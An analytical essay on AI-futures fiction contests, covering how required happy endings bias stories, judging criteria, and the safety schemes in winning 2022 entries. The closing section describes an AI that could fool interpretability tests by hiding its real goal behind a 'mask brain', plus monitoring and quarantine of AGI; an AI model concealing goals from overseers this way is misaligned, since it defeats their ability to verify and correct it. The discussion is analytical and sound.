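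Reading the stories would also teach the official very little about which institutions help. Every story ends in a good 2045, so everything in it seems to have worked, whether it's a treaty that prevented a war or a committee that achieved nothing. To tell the two apart, a reader would need stories in which people set up the same treaty or committee and things went badly, and the contest didn't allow those.

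### Who could change it?

The remedy depends on separating background variables from actions, but most of Kokotajlo's examples are a mixture of both.

| Variable | The part nobody can change | The part somebody could change |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | How much AI improves for a given amount of research and computing power | How much computing power governments let developers use |
| Alignment difficulty | Whether a given training method produces the goals its developers intend | Which methods and kinds of system developers choose, and how long they test them |
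| Warning shots | Whether small failures tend to come before large ones | Whether companies report small failures, and whether anyone investigates |
| Public caution | What people have already lived through | What governments, companies and journalists tell them next |

His COVID list also mixes things governments could influence with things they couldn't. They couldn't choose how infectious the original virus was, but they could get more people to obey a lockdown by paying them to stay at home. A writer who gives her country high compliance is describing an action if she mentions generous sick pay, but setting a variable in her own favour if she gives no reason.

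The answer also depends on who is reading. An American president could limit the number of chips in a data centre, but a charity with a few dozen staff could not. Characters in a story may therefore control things that its readers can't. The institute wanted ideas for projects that it could run, fund or argue for, so the useful distinction for its purposes is between what it could influence and what it couldn't. A writer can show this distinction by saying who acted and what they gave up to do it.

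### A realistic world is hard to save

Kokotajlo suggested that judges mark entries on the realism of their background variables but not of the actions in them. That would encourage writers to put their wishful thinking into the actions. An entrant could make alignment as hard as the judges considered realistic, then have every government sign a treaty within a week. It may be fine to aim for something difficult, but a planner choosing between two difficult options needs to know whether one has a 1 in 20 chance of working and the other 1 in 1,000.

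His own team later had trouble writing a good ending. In the more hopeful branch of *AI 2027*, the team warns that it doesn't endorse many of the actions and that the story makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. When a reader asked for a good ending based on actions the team did recommend, one of the writers replied that they had tried to write something closer to that. In the outline, the leading American and Chinese projects stop after finding evidence that their systems are badly misaligned. The two countries sign a treaty to pause, and researchers take one to 20 years, or longer, to solve alignment. People drive this treaty, unlike the AI-driven one in the published branch.

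Most of that outline consists of actions, as Kokotajlo had advised in 2022. But it starts with a warning shot, in which clear evidence of misalignment arrives before it is too late. Even a team that knew the objection well relied partly on a favorable background variable.

### If the story only describes what people want

One commenter replied to Kokotajlo that people would understand the contest as describing a utopia and wouldn't expect it to explain how to solve alignment. Most of his objection doesn't apply to stories used that way. If a story shows a nurse in 2045 who works three days a week and spends the other four with her family, readers can decide whether they would like that life without knowing how long takeoff lasted.

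But some preferences depend on the variables. A reader might be happy for AGI to run the hospitals in a story where it has never made a serious mistake, but want human doctors back if the story gave it a one in ten chance of pursuing its own goals.

The Future of Life Institute says on its contest page that letting entrants be as hopeful as possible would help show which worlds are desirable, "and potentially how to get to a more desirable reality". It calls the entries "detailed roadmaps". Kokotajlo's objection applies directly to roadmaps, because people are supposed to follow them.

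A reader can still take individual ideas from an optimistic story if she checks whether each one would help in a less fortunate world. The legal duty for AI assistants to serve their users, which came out of the 2019 summit, would be useful whether takeoff lasted one year or 20. A plan to agree on safety rules in the late 2030s would help only if takeoff were slow or started late.

### Luck, effort and rockets

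Aguirre, who posts on the forum as aaguirre, accepted Kokotajlo's main point. He wrote that the interesting cases are those where things turn out well "due to agency rather than luck". He thought any good future would probably owe something to luck, but that part was less useful to study. He said the institute would consider adjusting the rules to emphasise this. Kokotajlo replied that explaining the problem to entrants might help a lot, but telling the people who hoped to learn from the results was much more important. Anyone who wanted to make one of the worlds real had "better make sure" its problems weren't unrealistically easy.

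Jackson Wagner, the commenter who later became a finalist, defended writing about unlikely futures. He thought someone who gives AGI a 70 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a 30 per cent chance of any kind of good outcome could reasonably write about the 30 per cent. He would worry about a story whose outcome had a 0.001 per cent chance, because readers might think it more likely than it was. His example was a communist revolution in America that hurts few people and leads to a planned economy that outperforms capitalism. He would think better of even that story if it tried to work out, step by step, the most peaceful route to a new kind of government.

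He pointed out that every wildly ambitious start-up began as an unlikely and overly specific story. For example, a company plans to build the first private rocket to reach orbit, then a much bigger one paid for by NASA cargo contracts, then a satellite internet business whose profits will pay for a colony on Mars.

That plan was unlikely because its steps were so hard to carry out. It didn't require the founders to change the strength of gravity, which they couldn't do, so it is the kind of story Kokotajlo's rule allows. A worldbuild in which alignment "turned out to be surprisingly easy" is closer to a rocket company that assumes weaker gravity. Wagner himself expected the contest to push people towards that kind of assumption. He called the objection fair but not devastating, because he saw a lot of value in imagining a good outcome that most people could agree on.

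After reaching the final, he returned to the thread and said where he had made things too easy. In his story, governments adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, along with other new institutions. He had made this look effortless and inevitable, though he considered it a long shot that would take many people a lot of work. He hoped the story would inspire that work, and felt this partly excused making it look easy. By Kokotajlo's standard, adopting a new institution is an action, so it can be as unlikely as the writer likes. But the story leaves out the work of getting the institutions adopted, which anyone trying to copy it would most need to know about.

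Wagner (2022), in *[Fiction] Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*, is franker about luck. In his story, he writes, humanity "lucks out and accidentally kick-starts a revolution in good governance". The timing is also lucky. In 2038, automated military systems bring America and China to the brink of war, and the scare leads governments to merge the top AI projects a few years before anyone discovers how to build a truly superhuman AI. If that discovery had come in 2037, the same governments would have been too late. Wagner warns readers not to treat his world, or any other entry, as a sign that alignment will work itself out, and he thought many other contestants hadn't realised that it was difficult.

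### "Pure propaganda"

Czynski, who had urged entrants to break the rules, was harsher. He argued that any truly good future would frighten people today, a view he took from "Eutopia is Scary", an essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Because the contest asked for futures that were both good and familiar, he thought every entry that followed the rules would be false. In his view, the institute would be lying if it used those entries in its public messages. Worse, he thought, it might come to believe them and choose its priorities accordingly.

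Wagner replied that if a good future really is good, there must be an honest way to describe it that shows why. He thought a description should at least give the right general impression. He rejected the idea that those who knew where humanity was heading should keep quiet about it, invent a pleasant future unrelated to the real one, which he called "pure propaganda", or dwell on the strangeness until people demanded to go somewhere else. Comparing infinity to the number of stars gives a better impression of it than comparing it to the number of apples in a bucket. America's founders would be horrified to hear that people now sit in front of machines all day and eat packaged food from factories, and would get a false idea of whether life had improved.

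Czynski replied that Wagner's phrase "pure propaganda" had "precisely described this contest". He saw no reason why a good life for beings very different from us should sound appealing in our language. Kokotajlo at first sided with Czynski. He asked whether a contest with artificial and unrealistic constraints wasn't propaganda, but said he would have supported it enthusiastically without them. Wagner pointed out that the contest was about 2045, which might come long before any final and unimaginable state of humanity. Kokotajlo agreed with that distinction and said he and Wagner were "basically on the same page now".

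A false story is a lie only if the teller knows it is false. The organisers didn't share Czynski's forecast and hadn't presented the worlds as predictions, so the charge of lying doesn't fit the contest itself.

Some of the plans for after the contest came closer to misleading people. The Future of Life Institute was considering working with screenwriters and film-makers on fiction based on the winning worlds, and placing some of the short stories in major media. A cinema audience wouldn't have read the contest's rules and might leave thinking that experts expected 2045 to look like the film, even though nobody involved had meant to mislead them. A line in the credits saying that the contest had required a good ending would remove most of the problem.

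Wagner thought the biggest risk of dishonesty was that the most plausible route to a peaceful 2045 might be one the institute was unwilling to publish, such as a secret group at Google DeepMind controlling events. Entrants who suspected this would write about America, Europe and China governing AI together, even if they thought that was less likely to work. Dropping the requirement for a good ending wouldn't solve the problem, because writers would still want their stories to be respectable enough to win.

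### When the ending has to be a disaster

Wagner suggested that the institute might run another contest about everything going horribly wrong, "just to even things out". Two years later the institute ran a similar contest, Superintelligence Imagined, though it didn't require every work to end in catastrophe.

A prompt that required a bad ending would distort stories in the opposite direction. In the invented example, 69 of the 100 futures are bad, and alignment is hard in 63 of those, or 91 per cent. The writer puts the overall chance that alignment is hard at 70 per cent, so requiring a bad ending shifts it by 21 percentage points, compared with 47 for a good ending. The shift is smaller because she already expects a bad future in which alignment is hard.

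The effect is reversed for an optimist, whose story changes more when the required ending is a disaster. If she thinks alignment is 90 per cent likely to be easy and the other numbers stay the same, a required good ending raises that probability to 99 per cent, and a required disaster lowers it to 67 per cent. Each writer's story changes most when she has to write the ending she thinks less likely.

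Reading equal numbers of both kinds of story would not remove the distortion either. For the first writer, alignment is easy in 77 per cent of good futures and 9 per cent of bad ones, so if a reader took half her stories from each contest, alignment would be easy in 43 per cent of them. To get back to 30 per cent, she would need 31 stories with good endings for every 69 with bad ones. She could work out that ratio only if she already knew how likely a good outcome was.

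Disaster stories can also mislead a policymaker, because every precaution in them fails. In the COVID version, vaccines don't work and nobody obeys the lockdown, and a government that believed this might not order vaccines. Writers can also make people implausibly foolish, with presidents who ignore ten warnings in a row. Kokotajlo's remedy also works for a bad ending. The writer starts with a realistic world, then shows realistic people making mistakes that lead to disaster. Such a story can be useful even if it is unlikely. For example, if thieves in the story steal an AI system through a cleaning contractor's account, a real laboratory can check its own contractors' accounts.

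Organisers could deal with the selection effect under either prompt by drawing the background variables at random before anyone starts writing. With 20 entrants and the first writer's odds, about 14 would have to start from a world where alignment is hard. All 20 could still aim for a good 2045, and readers could see which institutions the 14 had to invent and the other six did not need.

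## What judges rewarded

Judging criteria affect which stories a contest receives as well as which ones the judges choose, because entrants read the criteria and write towards them.

Suppose 100 people plan to enter a contest, and 40 of them would write a hopeful story if nobody told them what the judges liked. When the organisers announce that they will reward hopefulness, half of the other 60 change their plans, so the contest receives 70 hopeful stories and 30 bleak ones. The judges pick one in five of the hopeful stories and one in 15 of the bleak ones, which gives 14 hopeful finalists and two bleak ones. The share of hopeful stories rises from 40 per cent of what people wanted to write to 70 per cent of the entries and 88 per cent of the finalists the public reads, so the writers caused more of the change than the judges did.

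If the organisers publish every entry, a reader can compare the finalists with the rest to measure how much the judges filtered out bleak stories. It is harder to measure how much the writers did so themselves, because nobody can read the bleak stories they gave up on.

### From 500 registrations to 20 finalists

Most registrations for the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest never led to a finished entry. The Millennium Project (2022), a futures research group whose team won a fourth prize, reported about 500 registrations and 144 finished entries. Its own entry was number 468, so each registration was probably a team. If so, around 350 teams gave up on the long entry form, nearly three times the 124 that the judges turned down.

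The judges had a month to cut the 144 entries to 20. If every entry was the maximum length, the stories and answers alone came to about 830,000 words, or 55 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Jones (2022), in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*, describes a process of "screening, reviewing and judging", so some entries may have been rejected at screening without every judge reading them.

The Future of Life Institute's launch post required each world to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules. It referred readers to the contest's website for definitions of the first two criteria and did not give the weight of each criterion.

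Aguirre informally explained "plausible" and "aspirational" on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. A plausible world should make sense, be consistent, obey the laws of physics and contain technology that could exist by 2045. An aspirational one is "a world that we would like to inhabit". Yelizarova described a lower standard in *IEEE Spectrum*'s *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI*. "We're not trying to push utopia," she said, only futures that are "not dystopian".

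Those two standards are far apart. A dull, fair, slightly poorer 2045 isn't dystopian, but few people would aspire to it. Aguirre's "we" is also ambiguous, since readers disagree about where they would like to live. The judges put Rapple's world, in which one AI system connects to nearly every human brain, in the final, though some readers would find it exactly what they hoped to avoid.

A later script contest defined "aspirational" more clearly. Hollywood, Health and Society, working with the institute and the Writers Guild of America East, invited pilot episodes for a television series set in an aspirational future. According to Jones, that meant a future the writers believed most people would like to live in, and one people could reach from the present. A judge could at least test the first part by asking people whether they would like to live there.

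### The public's month

The institute published the 20 finalists online and gave the public a month to vote and comment. The judges considered this feedback when they ranked the finalists, but the organisers didn't say how much it would count.

Finalists had a strong incentive to bring in their own supporters. The Millennium Project noted that its video had drawn more than 1,000 visits and 100 likes. Wagner, who disclosed that he was a contestant, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to read some of the finalists' entries and send the institute their views, and recommended his favourites. A vote gathered this way partly measures how many people each team knows, so the judges had good reason to treat it as advice.

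The winners were announced on 30 June, two weeks later than planned. Mako Yass of Auckland took first place with "To Light", according to *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about eight of the entries. The launch post had promised two second prizes, but separate episodes of the series give second place to three worlds, "Peace Through Prophecy", "Crossing Points" and "Core Central", perhaps because they tied.

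### Where $100,000 came from

The prizes in the launch post don't add up to the advertised purse:

| Prize | Number | Each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Judges' discretion | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |
| All | up to 23 | | up to $70,000 |

The team bonus explains the rest. Five-person teams won double, so the prizes would have totaled $140,000 if such teams had won them all. *IEEE Spectrum* gave that figure as the maximum, while the institute's own pages list "$100,000+" in one place and "up to $100,000" in another.

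These are all advertised figures, and the amount the institute paid depended on the size of the winning teams. If the bonus rose evenly with each extra member, a team of average size, about 2.4 people, would have received roughly 36 per cent more than a solo winner. If the winning teams averaged that size, the ranked prizes would have cost about $82,000, or about $95,000 with all the discretionary prizes. A third second-place prize would have raised the total above $100,000.

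The discretionary prizes let judges set aside the criteria. Aguirre said they might "just really love a movie" and reward it even if the rest of the entry wasn't a winner. There were 18 ranked prizes for 20 finalists, so a finalist was almost certain to win some money.

### Rewarding fear, then rewarding an essay

Two years later the same institute wanted danger. Nine judges scored the entries to Superintelligence Imagined on three criteria, which the Future of Life Institute set out on the contest page:

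- how well the work conveys the risks of superintelligence to its intended audience
- scientific accuracy and plausibility
- accessibility and portability, meaning how easily many people could see it in many settings.

The institute called conveying risk the most important criterion and warned that entries weak on it were "very unlikely to succeed". It valued plausibility mainly because an unrealistic picture of the risks would be unlikely to make people take them seriously. Writers in an AI Impacts workshop fix an implausible step because it may be wrong, whereas under the 2024 criteria an error mattered mainly if viewers might notice it and stop believing the story.

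The judges' backgrounds suited this purpose. Six of the nine mention work in communications in their biographies, including a brand strategist and the adviser who ran media strategy for Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Another judge headed compliance for Google's hardware division.

The judges gave the top prize to *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd set in a television writers' room. The writers have to make a superintelligence their next season's villain, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would become a villain. The institute had budgeted $50,000 for five winners and added $20,000 for this film because it delivered the contest's message and was entertaining.

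The five other winners were a set of magazine covers from the future, two explanatory videos, a multimedia story about a president's mysterious plan, and a graphic novel set on a spaceship returning from Mars. No work of prose alone won money, but a short story published as an e-book in English and French received an honourable mention.

Judges' published comments often concern length and production. Eddy Altmann struggled to stay engaged through an 80-minute animated film, and Justin Liang lowered a 34-minute film's accessibility score because of its length. Alexis Harrell excused some exaggeration in the graphic novel because readers expect sensationalism from a comic book, and she thought most of its predictions built on current research.

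The contest also led to work that might not exist otherwise. The maker of one winning video interviewed Yoshua Bengio for it, and said Bengio probably wouldn't have taken part without the contest.

For its 2025 Keep The Future Human *Creative Contest*, the institute narrowed its request to creative work based on a single text, Aguirre's essay of the same name, which argues for closing "the gates on AGI and superintelligence". Entrants were advised to set aside two or three hours to read it. Aguirre and his colleagues judged entries on their engagement with the essay and the contest's aims, their creative execution, and their accessibility and portability.

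Those aims included spreading the essay's ideas and motivating people to act on them. Even an excellent reply arguing that Aguirre was wrong would have failed to serve them, although it engaged with the essay. None of the three criteria mentions accuracy or plausibility, though entrants who understood the essay might have picked up some realism from it.

The judges considered the whole entry, including its title, thumbnail image and plan for reaching an audience. A strong plan could also earn a $500 grant. Entries could take no more than 20 minutes to read or watch, so a full entry to the 2022 contest would have been too long.

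A 2022 entry would also have carried the wrong message for the 2025 contest, because every 2022 world had to combine AGI with a bright future, and Aguirre's essay tells people not to gamble on that outcome. The 2025 contest, Keep The Future Human, still allowed some hopeful entries. It suggested a 3,000-word story about someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish, and one possible special prize was for the best positive vision of the future.

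### Hope as a score

Existential Hope made hopefulness one of four criteria in its AI Futures Challenge of 2026. Its team asked these questions of each world, according to Existential Hope's contest page:

- **Imagination:** does it show something new?
- **Ambition grounded in reality:** does it aim for something big, while a reader could still trace a path there from today?
- **Coherence:** do technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together?
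- **Hopefulness:** is it worth building towards, "meaningfully good without feeling naive"?

Splitting the judgment this way can help judges notice which kind of realism a story lacks, which they may miss if, as in 2022, the only word they have for it is "plausible". A world can be coherent without a believable route from the present, as in many fantasy novels.

Entrants first had to take a free 90-minute online course. In announcing it, elte wrote that the Foresight Institute wanted to involve more people, especially those outside technical fields, and that the course probably wouldn't teach new concepts to readers already worried about AI. According to the Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, the Future of Life Institute was a partner in making the course, and Aguirre gives one of the guest lectures.

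A compulsory course influences writers more than a list of criteria does, because it gives them ideas as well as goals. The online gallery of worlds by people who took the course hints at this. In one world, "Promptopia 2035", AI exists mainly as "Tool AI", the name the Foresight Institute gave to one of its own two scenarios. In two others, centralised corporate technology has collapsed or given way to something more open. But people who already like such ideas may also be more likely to take the course, so the gallery can't show whether the course led writers to them.

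Existential Hope promised to show every submission in the gallery, so readers could compare the winners with the other entries. It also allowed entrants to use AI tools. These make finished prose and pictures easier to produce, which should shift the competition towards ideas.

One contest offered $5,000 for the best world overall and $1,000 each for the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and for the most inspiring vision. Separate prizes can reward an entry that is excellent in one respect and ordinary in the others, whereas a single ranking tends to favour entries that are good at everything.

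The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the first-place entry in an earlier contest it ran, a world where AI-powered prediction markets improve democracy and policy. Wagner's finalist entry for the Future of Life Institute also relied on prediction markets. Judges may have favoured the idea, or it may be popular with the people who enter these contests, but two entries aren't enough to tell.

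### Fables and short stories

Organisers of short-fiction contests have asked for much less detail about the future. The AI Fables Writing Contest of 2023 offered $3,000 in prizes and drew 33 to 40 submissions in about two months, depending on how the organisers counted. A writing retreat that September produced about 21 more stories and scripts without offering a prize.

The organisers explained each award by naming an idea the story made clear. Richard Ngo won with "The King and the Golem", about how hard it is to verify that anyone or anything deserves trust. Alexander Wales came second with a story in which people defer to an adviser who decides better than they do, until small errors add up to a calamity. A fable can make an idea clear without dates, companies or an account of how the adviser came to exist, so its writer avoids nearly every objection a realism critic would raise. Without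 dates, though, readers learn one way things could go wrong but not when it might happen.

The Protopian Prize of 2026 asked for something between a fable and a worldbuild. Its *Write the story of humanity's future* invited stories of people "meeting obstacles, and making real change". The public AI category covered AI that people build for public benefit, with suggestions including collective ownership and tools that complement human strengths. The other category covered institutions that give people more control over their societies. The prize's notice for its launch seminar also mentioned "actionable steps to get us there".

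The obstacles help with a weakness in the 2022 contest, where Wagner had made adopting new institutions look effortless. But a protopian future has to come gradually, so a writer who expects AI to transform the world within a year can't tell a protopian story about it without changing her forecast.

Schroeder, one of several novelists on the panel, told entrants not to imitate him or "pander" to the judges' ideas. That advice may have made the stories more varied in style, but it couldn't do much to vary their politics, because the call favored collective over corporate ownership and had no category for entrants who thought companies would run AI better.

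Much more money has since gone into hopeful film. XPRIZE (2026) offered more than $3.5 million for trailers or short films of about three minutes that show a hopeful future made possible by technology. AI was only one possible subject. The four judges included the novelist Neal Stephenson and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. A three-minute film can make people want a future, but it has hardly any time to explain how they would get it.

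The larger contests compare like this:

| Contest | What the work had to do | Test of realism | Credit for reaching an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | Show a good 2045 | Plausible and consistent with the ground rules | Public feedback on finalists |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Convey danger | Scientific accuracy and plausibility | Yes |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Spread an essay's ideas | None listed | Yes, including a distribution plan |
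| AI Futures Challenge, 2026 | Offer hope | A path from today, and coherence | None listed |
| Protopian Prize, 2026 | Show a better, imperfect future | Attainable by steady progress | None listed |

### One bleak story, three score sheets

In a hypothetical story called "The Harbour Office", the government of a port city hands its licensing decisions to an AI system over ten years. Each step is legal, popular and sensible. In 2041 an inspector believes that the system has wrongly refused a ferry operator's licence, and she finds that no official has the authority or the knowledge to overrule it. Nobody dies in the story. The author has shown her drafts to two lawyers and a programmer and fixed every problem they found.

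The author considers a second version, in which a court restores human review in the last two pages. She thinks this is unlikely because by then the court's judges rely on the same system. Her rival has written a cheerful story in which AI cures most diseases and every country becomes a democracy, with little explanation of how.

The table gives invented marks out of ten under three contests' criteria, with invented weights. Conveying risk counts double in the 2024 contest because the institute called it the most important criterion. All other criteria count equally.

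| Contest and criterion | Original | With the court ruling | Cheerful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: plausible | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 2022: aspirational | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| **2022 average** | **5** | **6** | **6.5** |
| 2024: conveys risk (double) | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2024: accuracy and plausibility | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 2024: accessibility | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| **2024 average** | **7.75** | **6.25** | **3.25** |
| 2026: imagination | 7 | 7 | 6 |
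| 2026: grounded ambition | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2026: coherence | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 2026: hopefulness | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| **2026 average** | **5.5** | **6.25** | **6** |

The original wins easily in 2024 but loses to the rival in the other two contests. In 2022 the average hardly matters, because judges could reject the story for breaking the rule against dystopias. The ruling makes it eligible for that contest, but the cheerful story still beats it.

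Under the 2026 ruling, the author can turn a loss into a win by submitting a hopeful ending she doesn't believe, which loses her two marks for coherence but gains her five for hopefulness. The judges would then be choosing honestly between two hopeful stories, without knowing that she also had a bleak version that was better argued. Existential Hope's phrase "without feeling naive" gives the judges some protection, if they can tell a rescue that grows out of the story from one added at the end.

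Averages also let a high mark make up for a low one. Organisers who care about realism could instead set a minimum, such as six out of ten for coherence, and rank only the entries that reach it. That would exclude the cheerful rival, but a minimum for hopefulness would also exclude the original version of "The Harbour Office".

### Stories for machines to read

Some organisers now value a text for how it might affect AI systems. Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, so a story published today may be used to train a future model. "Hyperstition" is the idea that a fiction can bring about what it describes. Hyperstition for Animals' *Writing Competition*, which closed in April 2026, offered $100 for each of the ten best essays on why AI systems should or will care about animals.

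The judges' choice matters much less here than in the other contests, because every submitted essay goes onto the open web, where a model could learn from the losing essays as easily as from the winning ones. The prizes work almost entirely by getting people to write. Entrants could submit as many essays as they liked but could not use AI to write them.

Hyperstition for Animals declares that "The Science Is Clear" and says scientists have shown that pro-animal text in training data makes models more ethical towards animals, but it cites no study. Even if the claim is true, a small contest may not have a noticeable effect. If the contest drew 1,000 essays of 2,000 words and a developer trained a model on ten trillion words, the essays would make up one word in every five million.

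In *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, the organisers of another contest, with $5,000 in prizes, reply that the web has little specific writing about AI and animals, and that much of it is negative. On a neglected subject, a few hundred texts could be a large share of the relevant training data. They also say that the usual practice of adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training is fragile, and would rather shape its values through the data.

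To track progress, they point to two benchmarks run by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that promotes this approach. One measures harm to animals, and the other measures compassion towards humans and digital minds. Benchmarks like these can show that one model answers more kindly than another, but not that the essays caused the difference, because developers change many other things between models.

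The research group Geodesic described a controlled experiment in a comment under *Silicon Morality Plays*, a progress report on a project that produces fiction as training data. Geodesic planned to train a model on the project's stories and compare it with a control model. The stories would carry a special marker that appears nowhere in the original training text.

A reader pointed out that people known online as spiralists already used the project's proposed marker symbol on Reddit, mostly to decorate headings, and the team agreed to find another. The concern makes sense if the theory is right, since a model would apply whatever it had learned about the symbol to the new stories.

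If the trained model behaved better than the control, that would support the general theory. But researchers would have chosen to include the dataset, while an essay on the open web must first pass a developer's filters.

Organisers can avoid that problem by giving the texts directly to people who train models. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and Sentient Futures hosted the Hyperstition for Good contest, and *Selected Stories* packages its six winners for uses that include fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on chosen material. The judges then decide what a model is trained on. Six stories can also influence a model far more in a small fine-tuning set than on the web.

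One winner disclosed that their entry, *The Uncertainty Log*, was "almost entirely Claude", written with targeted prompts. The page *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve* offers to generate an essay or story from a description. A text that an existing model can write on request may teach the next model little that its predecessor hadn't learned. It might still help by making a rare way of thinking more common.

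It isn't obvious who should judge such writing. The critic who reviewed a contest for AI-written fiction in Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026) at first found the results "not slop" but "not especially good", while ChatGPT rated them very highly. The critic's opinion counts if a story is meant to please people, but neither opinion shows whether a story would train a model well, because a reader's enjoyment doesn't measure how a text changes a model's behaviour.

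Under this theory, organisers also have reason to worry about bleak stories that lose. If models pick up norms from fiction, "The Harbour Office" might teach a future system that people will let it keep power as long as each step is popular. The widely praised film *Writing Doom* has a similar problem because it is about how a superintelligence would become a villain. The Future of Life Institute paid for it to warn people, but by the reasoning of Hyperstition for Animals, a transcript could also teach models to act like the villain.

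## What the contest entrants wrote

The entry form for the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest asked how AGI had stayed safe, and the winners gave very different technical answers. In Mako Yass's first-prize entry, researchers find out what an AI expects to happen without letting it know that they are asking. In the entry by a team of Cambridge academics, one system helps run the world while thousands of people watch it. One third-prize entry confines its AGI, and another raises its AI systems in nurseries. The institute interviewed eight winning teams for a podcast the following year, and several described the parts of their worlds they doubted.

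### Keeping an AGI safe

Yass wrote *To Light* alone. He told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that he entered because other people were explaining why nobody could satisfy the contest's requirements. He thought they had "a really good point, but there were holes in it", and that he could get through one.

He accepted much of what the sceptics feared. In his world, as developers train stronger systems, one of them is likely to start making its own plans quite suddenly, and nobody will be able to switch it off. Researchers therefore need to know what a system would do before they release it. Yass calls his method "demoncatting", from "demonstration of cataclysmic trajectory":

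1. Researchers decode the way the AI stores its knowledge. They look for patterns that any well-informed system should contain, such as the relations between sky, sea and land, and work outwards from those.
2. They find the process by which the AI asks itself questions, and insert their own.
3. They ask what it expects after its release, for instance whether anything like a human will be walking around in 100 years.
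4. If the answer is alarming, they take it to world leaders.

The podcast's host gives the example of a team reporting that its new system predicts humans will be extinct within 50 years of its release. Alarmed, governments form a worldwide alliance, the Allied World for Strong Artificial Intelligence (AWSAI), whose members build a safe AGI together.

Yass concedes that an AI could fool the test. It might build a "mask brain", which sincerely believes harmless things, and keep its real goal in a small hidden part that the researchers never find. The test can also raise a false alarm. In *To Light*, people can move their minds into a tougher medium than flesh, so an AI that expected this good outcome might truthfully predict that the number of human bodies will collapse.

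Neither fault ruins the plan, because the test only has to produce frightening and truthful answers about real systems often enough that governments stop racing. It doesn't have to certify any system as safe. Stopping the race would solve the political problem, but the alliance must still solve the technical problem of building an AGI that wants what people want. The story mostly assumes that it succeeds.

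The Cambridge team's *Core Central*, which won a second prize, describes a single AGI with branches everywhere. According to CSER, one of the two research centres behind the entry, the AGI's main computer is underground in Antarctica and directs regional "Cores". The Cores act largely on their own because signals take too long to travel. Most people deal only with Avatars, friendlier and often embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. John Burden, a member of the team, told the Future of Life Institute that he was thinking of an octopus, which has much of its brain in its tentacles.

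Several AI systems run out of control early in the timeline, and the scares lead people into safety research. The researchers develop "intent analysis", a way of finding out what a system intends to do and how. To show why the "how" matters, Burden retells a story he saw online, in which software built to remove unlicensed music from the internet also removes it from people's memories. Anyone who had read the software's plan as well as its goal would have stopped it. Burden admits that nobody has worked out the technical details of intent analysis, and that an AI might deceive itself about its own intentions.

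After AGI arrives, a new United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, watches for Cores that drift from their purpose. If one does, Core Central would probably remove the faulty part, as a body destroys cancerous cells. Burden stresses that the agency can only keep an aligned system aligned, so the world's safety depends on work done before the agency existed. The interview doesn't raise another weakness, which is that some of the inspectors answer to the system they inspect. An AI system created the agency, and its officers include Avatars, which take instructions from the Cores.

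Jackson Wagner's entry, World-88, has no comparable safety technique, because he thought the world would first need governments able to use one. In his summary, governments adopt prediction markets and liquid democracy, in which each citizen can vote or hand the vote to someone they trust. Countries that make these reforms grow faster, so rivals copy them, and each reform makes the next easier to pass. By the time AI becomes really dangerous, governments are competent enough to notice the danger and agree on a plan.

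In this story, prediction markets would be least useful for judging the main danger, that AI will kill everyone. Nobody who bet on that could ever collect, so the price of the bet wouldn't be very informative. A government would need markets on nearer events, such as whether a named laboratory will catch a system deceiving its testers within the next year. It would then have to decide for itself what those events implied.

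*Hall of Mirrors*, a third-prize winner, is set in a 2045 with one true AGI, a DeepMind system called Siren, which nearly everybody avoids. Its keepers let it write music and a few books on carefully chosen subjects. They screen people closely and keep checking on even those who have only heard the music. Everything else runs on narrower AI, which could in principle replace office workers but can't do original mathematics. In the Future of Life Institute's episode on this world, its lead author, Michael Vassar, says the world would end almost immediately if Siren were allowed to affect it more than very slightly.

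*Digital Nations*, by a Kenyan team, also won a third prize. In its world, AI systems are modelled on biological brains and have a rich inner life. People raise these "digital persons" in digital nurseries, and most of them grow up fond of humanity, according to the Future of Life Institute's account. This approach to safety would work only if upbringing affects machines roughly as it does children. But children are born with human instincts, which designers would have to give a digital person.

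### Who runs the world in 2045

| World | How AGI stays safe | Who holds power | New institution or practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Light* (first prize) | Tests expose what an AI expects, and a global alliance builds a safe one | The alliance at first, then everyone, with equal shares of all resources | AWSAI |
| *Core Central* (second prize) | Intent analysis, then constant monitoring | National governments that all rely on one AI system | Preservation and Alignment Organisation |
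| World-88 (Wagner's entry) | Capable governments agree on a joint plan | Reformed governments | Prediction markets and liquid democracy in government |
| *Hall of Mirrors* (third prize) | Quarantine | A few companies in America, and a strong state in China | Therapy that settles disputes, first in prisons and then everywhere |
| *Digital Nations* (third prize) | People raise AI systems from infancy | States, alongside communities without territory | Digital nations |

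The contest rules required a steady balance of power between the United States, the EU and China. Several winning entries kept all three but gave them much less power. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Microsoft, Amazon, Tesla and Walmart are almost the only American organisations that can still organise anything large, and politicians work mainly by influencing their followers. In *Core Central*, every government has brought the AI into its administration by 2043, because countries that refuse fall behind their neighbours. By the end of the timeline, the world is about to vote on merging into one state.

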